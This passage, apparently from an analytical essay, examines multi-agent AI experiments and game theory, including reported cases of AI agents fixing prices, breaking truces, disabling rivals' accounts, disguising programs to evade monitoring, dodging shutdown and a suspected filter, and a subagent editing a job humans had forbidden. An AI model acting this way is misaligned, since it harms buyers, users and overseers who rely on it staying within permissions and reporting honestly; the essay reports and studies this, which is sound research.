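| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

GPT-6.1 Sol chose A about equally often whether agents shared a number (160 of 216 times) or had different ones (158 of 216), but with a shared number, whole groups made the same choice. In a related test, Sol never chose B when its number was below 0.7 and usually chose B when it was higher, a rule nobody had suggested. Haiku ignored the numbers until it was given a rule. When Ezaki and colleagues told agents with numbers below 0.22 to choose B and the rest to choose A, Haiku and Sol followed the rule exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average. They fell short of eight because the number of agents with low numbers varied from group to group.

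This is the best evidence here that identical inputs cause crowding, because the researchers changed only how they distributed the inputs. It also counts against the idea that stronger models will solve the problem by reasoning. Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both reasoned at medium effort, but without a number to set them apart, they crowded onto A as much as the other models did.

### How alike will agents be in practice?

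Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes similar failures in freer settings. In one experiment, 30 agents built on the same model started at the same time to write a game together, and 18 of them gave the same name to their branch (a separate line of work in the shared code). In another, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to each other settled on the same strategy and then all defected at once, which sharply reduced their rewards.

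Anthropic's explanation is that agents differ only in their model, their context and the software around the model, so agents that share all three will act alike even when they have many options. The branch name fits this explanation very well, since only their similarity would lead 18 agents to choose it. The flood of requests is weaker evidence, because an agent that asks more often improves its own chances at the expense of the rest, so quite different agents could have flooded the system too. The simultaneous defection is a reason for caution about the argument for cooperating with a twin, because the agents were alike enough to choose the same moves, but those moves included defection.

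Anthropic expects agents in real deployments to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models, though it still expects them to be more alike than people. The experiments with numbers support the expectation of more variation for some models, since one irrelevant number was enough to spread Sol and Gemini across two servers. Whether agents synchronize also depends on how information is presented to them. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026), Ezaki and colleagues found that GPT agents synchronized when they read one another's positions as numerical summaries but not when they read them as histograms. Claude agents showed the reverse pattern when the interaction between them was strong.

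But variety helps only if it changes the agents' choices. Nine Haiku agents with different numbers still all made the same choice. The four models that crowded onto server A came from two companies, so a group that mixed them would presumably have crowded there too. I expect different histories to prevent accidents such as the shared branch name, but to help much less when many agents read the same public signal that clearly favors one option. Competing sellers that watch the same price listings are in that position, and in another of Anthropic's experiments such agents matched one another's prices to the penny.

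## What do AI agents do when they compete in a market?

Sellers that match one another's prices to the penny may be colluding or competing as hard as they can. To tell which, we need to know how far the matched price is above their costs. Economists have two standard models for predicting the price that competition should produce, one in which sellers choose prices and one in which they choose quantities.

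### Competing on price

In Bertrand competition, several sellers offer the same product and buyers go to whoever is cheapest. Suppose each unit costs a seller 10, and buyers will buy 100 units a round at any price up to 14. If two sellers both charge 14, each sells 50 units and earns 200. A seller that drops to 13.99 sells all 100 and earns 399. The other seller then has a reason to charge 13.98, and so on, until the price is 10 or a cent above it. If they meet only once, two sellers are enough to compete away almost all the profit.

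If they meet repeatedly, the threat of retaliation can hold the price up, as it did for the upkeep of the trams. Suppose *n* sellers share the price of 14, and if anyone undercuts it, they all charge 10 forever. Let Π be their total profit per round at the shared price, here 400. A loyal seller earns Π/*n* in every round, which is worth (Π/*n*)/(1 − δ) in total. A seller that undercuts takes almost all of Π once and nothing afterwards. Loyalty is at least as good when

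(Π/*n*)/(1 − δ) ≥ Π, so δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

| Sellers | Profit per round from loyalty | Profit from undercutting once | Lowest δ that sustains the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | about 400 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 133 | about 400 | 0.667 |
| 8 | 50 | about 400 | 0.875 |
| 100 | 4 | about 400 | 0.99 |

Collusion gets harder with more sellers because each gets a smaller share of the profit by colluding but could still take the whole market by undercutting the others. The total profit Π cancels out, so the threshold is the same for a shared price of 11 as for 14. The sellers still have to settle on a price, and they may disagree about which if their costs differ.

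Collusion is also harder when sellers are slow to detect undercutting. With eight sellers and a δ of 0.9, keeping to the collusive price is worth 1.25Π. Undercutting is worth Π if the other sellers respond after one round, but 1.9Π if they take two.

A market with many AI sellers may not be competitive, because software can change prices very often, which brings the discount factor per round, δ, close to 1. If each round has a one-in-ten chance of being the last, δ is at most 0.9 and no more than ten sellers can sustain a high price. But a discount factor of 0.9 per year is about 0.9997 per day, so by this formula more than 3,000 sellers that reprice daily could collude.

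For patient agents, mistakes are a bigger obstacle to keeping prices high. If each seller independently has a 99 per cent chance of keeping to the agreed price in a given round, all of them keep to it in 92 per cent of rounds when there are eight sellers, but in only 37 per cent when there are a hundred. If sellers retaliate permanently, one lapse ends the arrangement. High prices also attract new sellers, who haven't agreed to anything. I expect large numbers of sellers to protect buyers mainly for these reasons, and much less because the agents are impatient.

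### Collusion without instructions

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple algorithms can learn to keep prices high. The algorithms competed on price in a simulated market and learned by trial and error which prices earned the most. They could not communicate, and nobody told them to collude. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, its rival did the same, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

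*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) extended the result to language models, which quickly reached high prices. Seemingly harmless changes to the prompt's wording substantially affected how high the prices went.

In a pricing game that Anthropic described in August 2026, three to eight agents sold goods in Bertrand competition. All had the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. In the first round, one agent pointed out that they all paid 10 and that a price war would only destroy their margins. It offered to coordinate who covered which niches. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors. After Anthropic removed every direct channel, they matched prices to the penny by watching a public listings board.

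The price floors are strong evidence that the agents tried to collude. The price matching, which Anthropic also calls collusion, is weaker evidence because sellers in a perfectly competitive market would charge identical prices too. The agents would have been sharing a profit if they all charged 14 but not if they all charged 10.01, and Anthropic doesn't give the price.

The game only loosely fits the condition derived above. The agents needed a δ of at least 0.667 in the smallest groups and 0.875 in the largest, but Anthropic doesn't report how long the game lasted, how the agents weighed future profits, or whether larger groups found it harder to keep their price floors. A sharper test would end the game with a known probability after each round. With a 20 per cent chance of ending, δ is 0.8, and up to five sellers could sustain a high price by threatening retaliation. If eight sellers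 also sustained it, this calculation couldn't explain why.

Anthropic suggests that one possible reason competition can disappear is that the agents all act alike. The argument for cooperating with a copy of oneself works as well for eighty copies as for two, so if similarity is the cause, the number of sellers should matter very little. The simultaneous defections in Anthropic's prisoner's dilemma are a reason to doubt this explanation.

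### Competing on quantity

In Cournot competition, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. A firm that produces a little more doesn't capture the whole market, so the firms still earn some profit when they compete.

Take two firms with no production costs and a price of 15 minus their total output. If the other firm produces *y*, a firm earns the most by producing (15 − *y*)/2. Both firms are doing this when each produces 5, which gives each a profit of 25. If each produces only 3.75, the price rises to 7.5 and each earns about 28.1. But a firm whose rival produces 3.75 can earn about 31.6 by producing 5.625. Using the same formula as for the prisoner's dilemma, permanent retaliation sustains the lower output when

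δ ≥ (31.6 − 28.1)/(31.6 − 25) ≈ 0.53.

For eight firms the threshold is about 0.72, lower than the 0.875 needed in price competition, because a cheat gains much less.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) ran a game with these payoffs using Google's Gemini Pro. Each agent ran in a separate session and could not talk to the others. Two agents started at the equilibrium output of 5. In the second round, one cut its output to 4. The other noticed and did the same, and by the fifth round both were producing 3.75, the level that maximised their joint profit.

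Yao and colleagues then made the opponent cheat by producing 5.625 in the sixth round. The agent retaliated by producing 5, then returned to 3.75 when the researchers cut the opponent's output to 2.5 in the next round. An agent also raised its output to 4.5 in the ninth round and 5.25 in the last. Agents that reasoned backwards from a known last round, as in the prisoner's dilemma, would have produced 5 throughout, but these agents cooperated for most of the game and cheated only near the end.

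In their second game, each agent bids for a share of a resource, pays its bid, and gets a share in proportion to it. In one version with two agents, the whole resource is worth 2 to each. At the equilibrium, both bid 0.5, and each gets half and earns 0.5. If both bid only 0.1, they still get half each but earn 0.9. One agent bid 0.1 while the other bid 0.2. The lower bidder calculated that its profit of about 0.57 was still better than 0.5, and it kept its bid at 0.1 to encourage the other to lower its bid. Over successive runs of ten rounds, the agents approached the outcome with the highest total payoff.

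This behaviour was partly prompted. The sample prompt for the resource game includes an explanation that everyone gains if all the bids fall together, and instructions to signal with a low bid, match low bids and punish high ones, which is roughly tit-for-tat. When prompted to maximise profit in the current round only, the agents settled at the equilibrium. When prompted to seek the highest total over all rounds, but without the tit-for-tat advice, they changed their choices slowly, and the result depended on their random opening moves. Agents that didn't know how many rounds there were behaved erratically.

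### A model of how the agents reason

Yao and colleagues propose that each agent acts as if it were maximising

own payoff + θ × (others' estimated payoffs) − (γ/2) × (sum of squared gaps between its choice and theirs).

The weight θ measures how much an agent cares about the others' payoffs. An agent with θ = 0 is selfish, and one with θ = 1 maximises the total payoff. The weight γ measures how much an agent dislikes choosing differently from the others. An agent can't see the others' payoffs, so it assumes they are in the same position as itself.

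The researchers inferred θ from what the agents did. In the quantity game, when an agent produces *x* and its competitor produces *y*, a small increase in the agent's output raises its own profit by 15 − 2*x* − *y* per extra unit and lowers its competitor's by *y*. If γ is 0, the agent stops increasing output when 15 − 2*x* − *y* = θ*y*. The agent that produced 4 against 5 therefore had a θ of (15 − 8 − 5)/5 = 0.4. By the fifth round, both agents had a θ of 1.

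They then wrote rules for how the weights change between rounds, based on the agents' written reasoning and their choices:

next θ = visibility × (rounds left/total rounds) × e^(−λE).

Visibility is 1 if the agent can see the others' individual choices and close to 0 if it sees only totals. E is how far the others exceeded the cooperative output, and λ sets how sharply trust falls in response. The weight γ rises when others exceed that output and falls when they make amends. It drops to zero in the last round, or when matching the others becomes too expensive.

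The general pattern is plausible, but the rule for θ doesn't fit the measurements. Cooperation lasted longer than the rule implies and then collapsed faster. In a ten-round game, the rule limits θ to at most 0.6 in the fifth round and 0.2 in the ninth, but the measured values were 1 and 0.6.

I also doubt the explanation for retaliation. Yao and colleagues treat the output of 5 as a sign that the agent disliked inequality, with γ at 1. But each firm also produces 5 at the ordinary equilibrium, so the agent may have just stopped cooperating. One choice per round isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

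Yao and colleagues have better evidence that fairness matters, which comes from how the agents respond to information. Groups of more than two agents learned to cooperate if they could see each other's choices, but acted erratically if they saw only the total, even though each agent's profit depends only on its own choice and the total. Yao and colleagues conclude that the agents are not fully rational. But an agent that doesn't know how many others there are can't work out its share of the cooperative output, so some of the erratic behavior is reasonable. When two agents valued the good very differently, they abruptly stopped cooperating and each pursued its own profit.

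### Price agreements between vending machines

Real markets also involve suppliers, stock and customers who complain. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a test from Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI models, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. In a competitive version called the Arena, several models operate machines at the same location.

The July 2026 contest had three competitors: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the models knew they were writing to other AI systems but not which ones, and they could complain to a management that never intervened. Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks, which cost them $1.50 a bottle, for less than $2.15. After the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, and Opus matched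 the new price the next day. Sol then asked the management to punish Opus for breaking the agreement.

A rough calculation shows why the floor was so fragile. Suppose the three machines sell 30 bottles a day between them. At $2.15, each earns $6.50 a day. On the day Sol undercuts, it sells all 30 and earns $19.20, a gain of $12.70. If the others match it and the price then stays at $2.14, each earns $6.40 a day, so Sol loses only 10 cents a day and takes 127 days to lose what it gained. If the others had instead dropped to $1.50 and stayed there, the gain would have been gone in two days. The condition for collusion assumes a punishment that severe, and matching the lower price is far too mild to replace it.

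TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Andon Labs counted 11 truces broken by Opus 5 across all the runs, 2 by Sol and 1 by Kimi. Opus noted that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, but later proposed splitting up products and setting price floors. Inc. Russia reports that Opus also offered its rivals wholesale discounts if they kept to retail prices that suited it, and threatened them with a price war if they refused.

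These counts don't adjust for how many agreements each agent made, and Opus may have had more to break because it proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games. They still suggest that Opus treated agreements as competitive tactics it was free to abandon, especially since it sometimes planned to break one while negotiating it.

Opus broke many agreements but finished second to Sol. TechFeed, a Japanese technology digest, puts the final balances at about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus and $3,200 for Kimi. TechRepublic notes that Sol won despite paying customers $655 in refunds, compared with Opus's $8.54. Opus's record $11,182 comes from its solo runs, where it had no rivals to betray, though some reports, including TechRepublic's, attribute it to this contest. Three models and six games are too few to show that betrayal costs money, and the models also differed in how well they bought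 stock and set prices.

### Why collude in one market and betray in another?

Part of the explanation is that a seller has to make a price agreement before it can break one. Anthropic's agents and Opus both tried to fix prices as soon as it looked profitable. Anthropic doesn't say how often its agents broke their price floors, so the contrast may be smaller than it appears.

The goals also differed. Anthropic's agents each maximised their own profit, whereas TechRepublic describes the mission in the Arena as making more money than the other models. If two sellers care only about their lead over each other, sharing a high price leaves them level, and so does a price war. Undercutting gives a positive lead, D, so the condition for cooperation becomes δ ≥ (D − 0)/(D − 0) = 1, which no δ below 1 satisfies. An agreement is then useful mainly for getting the rival to raise its price before undercutting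 it. With three sellers, two can still gain by working together against the third, but neither has much reason to remain loyal.

How quickly rivals could respond may also have mattered. A vending machine operator could undercut its neighbours for a day before they responded. Sellers that watch a shared listings board may be able to match a price cut before it brings in many customers, which leaves little reason to make one. The vending machines also ran on models from three companies, so an operator had less reason to expect its rivals to act as it did.

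But incentives can't be the whole explanation, because models have behaved very differently in the Arena. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes an early contest in which Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, though less than earlier models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was later the only one of three competitors to initiate price collusion, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

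In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published two months after the Opus 5 contest, none of the three models took part in a cartel. Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and rejected it every time. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games and finished with an average of $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7.

Opus 5.5 still invented price quotes when bargaining with suppliers and refused refunds to customers, so the change in its behavior looks more like a rule against price-fixing than a general concern for fair dealing. The rivals also changed between the two contests, so they are not a clean comparison. A simpler explanation is that Opus 5.5 just lacked willing partners, but it rejected collusion in its own reasoning, which counts against this.

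### How far the prompt and the simulation explain it

In some earlier runs of the vending test, the system prompt told the model to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance. Critics reasonably say that this makes misconduct hard to interpret, because a model may take the instruction as permission, and an honest person can still bluff in a board game. Others reply that if developers want a model to have ethical standards of its own, the instruction is a fair test of those standards.

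I think agents' behaviour in a market depends on their instructions. A firm that deploys a pricing agent will very likely tell it to maximise profit, so collusion under that prompt is relevant evidence of how deployed agents would behave. Few firms would tell an agent to do whatever it takes or to finish ahead of two particular rivals, so betrayal under those instructions is less informative. Yao and colleagues' resource game is the weakest evidence of what agents do without being told to, because the sample prompt included the cooperative strategy.

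The models also knew that the vending business was simulated. Inc. Russia reports that the researchers acknowledged this and saw the results more as individual observations than as a basis for confident comparisons between models. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, still doesn't think the artificial setting is a reason to dismiss the results. He argues that people usually know the difference between a game and real life, but nobody has shown that current models do.

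Models that know they are in a simulation could behave better or worse than they would in a real market. A model that thinks it is playing a game may betray rivals it would otherwise treat fairly, so Opus 5's broken agreements may overstate the danger. A model that suspects a safety test may refuse to collude because someone is watching, so Opus 5.5 may be more willing to collude than its refusals suggest.

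Real markets would be a better test, but they offer little evidence yet. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models devise real businesses and compete to make the most profit. Several of the businesses listed had made four sales or fewer and were losing money, and they sold such different things that they had little opportunity to fix prices.

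## What happens when agents are given incompatible goals in a shared workplace?

In the August 2026 study that also included the pricing game, Anthropic gave agents goals that couldn't all be met. In each episode, three copies of one Claude model worked on separate virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. A fourth machine ran a *backend*, the part of a service that its users don't see. Each agent had to move the backend from Python to a different programming language, one to Rust, one to Go and one to TypeScript. None of the agents knew at the start that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

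### How a mix-up becomes a fight

An agent that deployed its Rust version would eventually find it replaced by a Go or TypeScript version. Nobody had told it that other agents were involved. Every model quickly assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing its work, and began to protect its own version and attack the others. The agents disabled one another's accounts and wrote programs that kept shutting down their rivals' programs. They also disguised what they were doing. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to disguise its Rust version as the TypeScript one so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring would ignore it.

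The word "paranoid" in TechRadar's headline, *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*, is only half accurate. Each agent correctly believed that someone was undoing its work, and was mistaken only about why.

A small calculation shows how easily this mistake feeds itself. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the other party is a saboteur and a 90 per cent chance that it is a colleague with different orders. The agent then discovers a disguised program that keeps shutting down its own. It thinks a saboteur would do this 80 per cent of the time and a colleague only 10 per cent of the time. The probability of a saboteur rises to

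(0.1 × 0.8)/(0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 0.47.

But a colleague who also feels under attack might do the same thing 80 per cent of the time. The discovery is then no evidence of sabotage, and the probability stays at 10 per cent. To see this, the agent has to realise that its own defences look like attacks to the colleague.

Agents can make a similar mistake without having incompatible goals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 describes a case from the company's monitoring of its internal use of the model. A faulty set-up sometimes started several agents on maths problems in the same directory, where they shared files and a limit on requests. Many of them shut down the agents they were sharing with, and used disguised names and decoys to try to avoid being shut down themselves. Some also wrongly concluded that a filter was reading their reasoning and stopping them for using certain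 words, so they changed their vocabulary. Their tasks didn't conflict, and separate directories would presumably have prevented all of this.

Anthropic calls such cases very rare, and this was the only one it observed. Something Anthropic had seen in real deployment inspired the later experiment, but the company doesn't say whether it was this case.

### How the fights ended

Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four kinds. In a settlement by force, one agent locked the others out. In a settlement by passivity, all but one refused to go on. In a truce, all three agreed to stand down or to settle the matter another way. The remaining episodes never settled.

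Most episodes with the two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or not at all, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models were over within two hours. About 118 of the 120 episodes with Mythos 5 (98 per cent) ended in a truce.

That figure covers only how the episodes ended. Mythos agents often locked their rivals out first, then restored their access and negotiated, and Anthropic counts these episodes as truces. One Mythos Preview agent considered revoking the others' access and noted that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed that harm against an endless fight that would leave the service unusable. Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and may use force sooner.

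In many of the episodes that ended well, the agents wrote apologies, removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had behaved badly.

### Asking what the order is for

To reach a truce like this, an agent needs to conclude that the others are following orders that happen to conflict with its own, and that fighting may defeat the purpose of its own order. The first conclusion is not enough, because an agent can recognize that its rivals mean no harm and still try to beat them.

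Suppose the person who asked for Go values a working backend in Go at 10, a working backend in another language at *v*, and a broken one at 0. Suppose a fight breaks the backend half the time and otherwise gives each agent an equal chance of winning. The Go agent then wins one time in six, and one of the others wins one time in three. Fighting is worth

10/6 + *v*/3,

and conceding is worth *v*. Conceding is better when *v* is above 2.5.

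As with the tram contract, the choice depends on how the agent reads its order. A literal reading puts *v* at 0, so the agent keeps fighting, whatever it believes about the others' motives. If it decides the user mainly wants a backend that is faster or easier to maintain, *v* could easily be above 2.5. The risk of damage also matters, because if fighting never broke the backend, conceding would not be better at any *v* below 10.

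The best evidence that some agents reasoned this way comes from the episodes in which a Mythos agent locked its rivals out and later let them back in. Once the others could no longer interfere, the agent had practically fulfilled its order as literally stated. It gave up that advantage anyway, which makes sense if it had come to care about something beyond the choice of language.

The agent may instead have expected a person to disapprove of the lockout, or suspected that it was being tested. According to the system card, Mythos 5 is somewhat more likely than many recent Claude models to consider that it may be in a test, but attempts to suppress this awareness didn't change its behaviour dramatically.

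Anthropic suspects that the agents that coordinated well did so by thinking about how the others would see the situation and react, which Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do. It also thinks an agent needs the judgement to stop and defer to a person, or find some other way out, when its orders are ambiguous. The written reasoning that Anthropic quotes fits this explanation. But the models also differ in age, ability and training, and Anthropic didn't test the effect of thinking about other agents separately from these differences, so the newer models may instead have learned to apologise sooner.

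### The tournaments

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents settled the conflict by agreeing to compare the backend's performance in each language and let the winner have the codebase. In the case that Anthropic describes in detail, the Rust agent won, and the Go and TypeScript agents conceded gracefully, giving up what their users had asked for.

The Rust agent had thought about this in advance. It wanted an objective criterion that everyone could verify, and it expected Rust to win. In its private reasoning, it called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled" and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping".

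Both halves of that description seem accurate. Speed is a common reason for choosing Rust, so the test was reasonable, but other tests would have been just as objective. Suppose the Rust version handles 100,000 requests a second, the Go version 80,000 and the TypeScript version 40,000, while the firm's engineers would need ten weeks to learn Rust, four to learn Go and one to learn TypeScript. Rust would win a test of speed, but TypeScript would win a test of training time. The agents have stopped fighting over the language, but whoever chooses the measure largely chooses the language. They therefore have to bargain over the procedure as well, which is the problem Torges described.

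It is harder to explain why the losers went along with the tournament. They probably weren't fooled, because all three agents ran on the same model. If the Rust agent could predict that Rust would win a speed test, the other two presumably could too. Nothing seems to have bound them to the result, either. Anthropic calls the tournament a "self-negotiated commitment device" but describes nothing that would have stopped a loser from restoring its own version, which makes it a promise rather than a commitment in Schelling's sense.

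The losing agents may have kept the agreement because they still preferred a working Rust backend to another fight. In the example above, a Go agent with *v* above 2.5 has no reason to break the agreement even after it has lost. The agents may instead have been disposed to keep their word even when fighting would have served their users better. Or they may all have found the same argument convincing simply because they were copies of one another.

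Researchers could test these explanations by giving the Go agent a good reason to insist on Go, such as that its user's engineers know no other language. This lowers *v*. If the agent learns this only after losing the tournament and goes back to fighting, it is calculating case by case. If it accepts the result anyway, it is following a rule about agreements.

### Is it a success if users lose what they asked for?

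A commentary on the experiment, *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), argues that the delegation failed even though the truce succeeded. Two of the three users lost what they had asked for because the agents made an agreement without consulting them.

However, at least two users were going to be disappointed with or without the truce, because the backend could end up in only one of the three languages. A victory by force disappoints the same number and adds a good deal of damage, and a fight that never ends may disappoint all three. A tournament differs because the agents openly take over the decision about who loses.

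Critics can reply that this is the problem. A lawyer may negotiate on a client's behalf but normally needs the client's consent to settle, because the client knows things about the case that the lawyer doesn't. Suppose the Rust and TypeScript users each value their own language at 10 and any other at 8, while the Go user values Go at 10 and any other at 1. If Rust wins, the three users get a total of 10 + 8 + 1 = 19. If Go wins, they get 8 + 8 + 10 = 26. Asking the three users how much they value each language might reveal this difference, which a speed test can't measure.

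An agent that settles easily is also easy to exploit, since an opponent can keep proposing tests the opponent expects to win. Giving way to a group can be much more dangerous than losing a choice of language. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it. He thinks it is important to find out how readily agents will drop their own task for one that a group gives them. Anthropic's system card has a small example of the same danger, in which a subagent treated its supervisor agent's instruction as permission to edit a running job, although both agents had noted that a human had told them not to touch it.

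But a user's instruction rarely covers everything the user wants. Anthropic points out that someone who asks an agent to buy new shoes also has a size and a budget in mind. Similarly, someone who asks for a backend in Go presumably doesn't want the agent to lock colleagues out of their accounts to get it. The agent may serve its user better by abandoning the instruction than by locking colleagues out to fulfill it.

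Training agents never to yield also carries a risk. Anderson warns that agents under pressure to resist exploitation may become more attached to whatever goal they have at the time, and so less *corrigible* (willing to let people correct or stop them). He doesn't claim to know how to balance this against the danger of too much deference.

Much of the disagreement goes away if we separate stopping a conflict from deciding who wins it. An agent can stop, repair the damage, restore the original Python version and ask for a human, which leaves the decision open to all three users. This seems clearly right when a few hours' delay does little harm, as is usually the case when a firm is changing programming languages. A tournament is harder to defend because, if its result is final, it takes away a choice that the users never delegated. It may be reasonable as a temporary measure if nobody answers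 and the service can't wait, provided that the agents keep the losing versions and tell the users what happened.

Anthropic counts both kinds of settlement as truces and doesn't say how many of each there were, so the 98 per cent figure doesn't show how often the users lost that choice.

### Who decides, and with whom?

Nobody was in charge in the experiment, and none of the three orders had priority. The commentary argues that a coordinator with real authority could have prevented the fight by choosing one language before work began. It also recommends controls the agents can't negotiate away: limits on resource use, a mechanism that halts the agents and returns contested decisions to people, no administrator access for ordinary workers, and someone other than the agents to judge whether the work is done. Without administrator access, the agents could hardly have disabled one another's accounts,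 but they could still have kept replacing one another's versions, since each needed permission to put its own into service.

Naming a leader may not be enough. In another part of its study, Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game together for 12 hours. In some runs, it made one agent the chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it, but this made little difference. The commentary attributes this to the agent having the title but no ability to cancel work, control a budget, or refer unclear points to a person.

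The newer models in that experiment mostly avoided conflict by working in separate files. With 80 agents, groups running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 submitted 876 and 980 sets of changes to the shared code, respectively, but few of those changes became part of the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but the typical agent hardly touched files that others had written. Only Sonnet 5 shared files and still got most of its work accepted. Agents that all have to replace the same backend can't avoid conflict by keeping to their own files.

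*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of agents, using models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, and got better results with leadership. It simulated groups of users who each had their own agent but shared something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four environments, the groups did worse than when a single agent served everyone, and some agents overrode other users' requests. When the agents shared a budget, a designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped. For the food orders, preventing agents from ordering until they had read their messages rescued more of the failed orders than running them again did.

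These results make it less likely that only Claude, or only agents that start out unaware of one another, lose users' requests. They are weaker evidence about the agents' aggression in the migration experiment, which depended on the researchers giving them contradictory orders and the power to lock one another out. The commentary is right that the 98 per cent should not be read as a rate for ordinary use, and Anthropic tried only one task.

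A more important limit for judging which dispositions do well is that all three agents in an episode were always copies of the same model, so a Mythos 5 agent that offered a truce was offering it to other Mythos 5 agents. Anthropic didn't test a Mythos 5 agent alongside two Sonnet 4.6 agents that kept escalating. The Mythos 5 agent might have locked them out within minutes, or it might have apologised, cleaned up its code and lost the backend.

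## Why might competition favour agents that follow rules, and when would it not?

*Rule-following* means acting on a general rule even when breaking it would serve the agent's goal better in the case at hand. For example, an agent might risk keeping a truce that its rivals may break. There are three arguments that rule-followers can outcompete agents that choose the best action case by case, even though those agents can do whatever the rule recommends and can also break it when that serves their goals better. A shared convention can prevent fights, a visible disposition to keep agreements can attract partners, and a rule can spare an agent calculations that it would often get wrong.

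### Letting the holder keep it

Biologists use the *hawk–dove game* to study contests between animals. Two agents compete for a prize worth 2. A hawk fights for it, while a dove gives way to a hawk and shares with another dove. When two hawks fight, each wins the prize half the time and loses 4 the other half, so its average payoff is (2 − 4)/2 = −1. The table gives the payoff of the agent on the left.

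| | Other plays hawk | Other plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

If half the agents play hawk, a hawk averages 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, and a dove averages 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Hawks earn less than doves when they become more common, because they meet one another more often, and earn more than doves when they become rarer. The population therefore settles at half hawks and half doves, which is wasteful because a quarter of all meetings end in a fight.

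Suppose every agent follows the rule "the holder keeps it", playing hawk if it reached the prize first and dove if it arrived second. An agent that is the holder half the time earns 2 in those meetings and 0 in the others, so it averages 1 and never fights. A lone hawk among these agents gets 2 as the holder and −1 as the newcomer, an average of 0.5. A lone dove gets 1 as the holder and 0 as the newcomer, which also averages 0.5, so neither can spread.

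A lone agent with the opposite rule, "the newcomer takes it", would average 0, because it would share prizes it could have kept and start fights it should have avoided. But the opposite rule would work just as well if everyone followed it. Since neither rule has better payoffs, agents that only calculate payoffs need a custom or a focal point to settle on one.

The rule also requires agents to agree on who the holder is. If both think they are the holder, they fight. When this happens in a fraction *e* of meetings, the average payoff falls to 1 − 2*e*. Once *e* passes one quarter, the rule does worse than the mixture of hawks and doves. Anthropic's migration agents were in a similar position, since each had an order that seemed to put it in charge of the backend.

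The main objection is that a case-by-case maximiser would obey this convention too. A newcomer that expects the holder to fight gets 0 by giving way and −1 by fighting, so it gives way even if it has no commitment to the rule. The two kinds of agent differ only when the stakes change. If a prize is worth 6 to the newcomer, fighting is worth (6 − 4)/2 = 1, so the maximiser attacks, while the rule-follower gives way and gets 0. The rule-follower's restraint helps the holder, which keeps a prize worth 2 instead of facing a fight worth −1. It helps the rule-follower too only if other agents treat the rule-follower better for showing restraint.

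### Being an agent that others will deal with

The philosopher David Gauthier built a theory of morality on that possibility in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He was answering the "Foole" in Hobbes's *Leviathan*, who thinks people should keep agreements only when doing so benefits them. Gauthier calls such a person a straightforward maximiser, which is another name for a case-by-case maximiser. A *constrained maximiser* does its part in arrangements that are nearly fair and efficient, provided it expects the others to do theirs. It behaves like a straightforward maximiser when it thinks it is dealing with them, which makes it harder to exploit.

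*Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained* (Esmaeili, 2021) compares the Foole with a constrained maximiser in two cases. If nobody's disposition affects how others treat them, the Foole does better. Against another Foole he earns as much as a constrained maximiser would, and against a constrained maximiser he earns more by cheating. If everyone can see everyone else's disposition, constrained maximisers cooperate with one another but not with the Foole, so he never gets the chance to cheat.

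Gauthier thought that real people are in between, or "translucent". Others can judge their dispositions with better than guesswork but without certainty. Let cheating a cooperator pay 1, mutual cooperation 2/3, mutual non-cooperation 1/3, and being cheated 0. The result depends on three numbers:

- *r* is the share of the population that is constrained.
- *p* is the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate.
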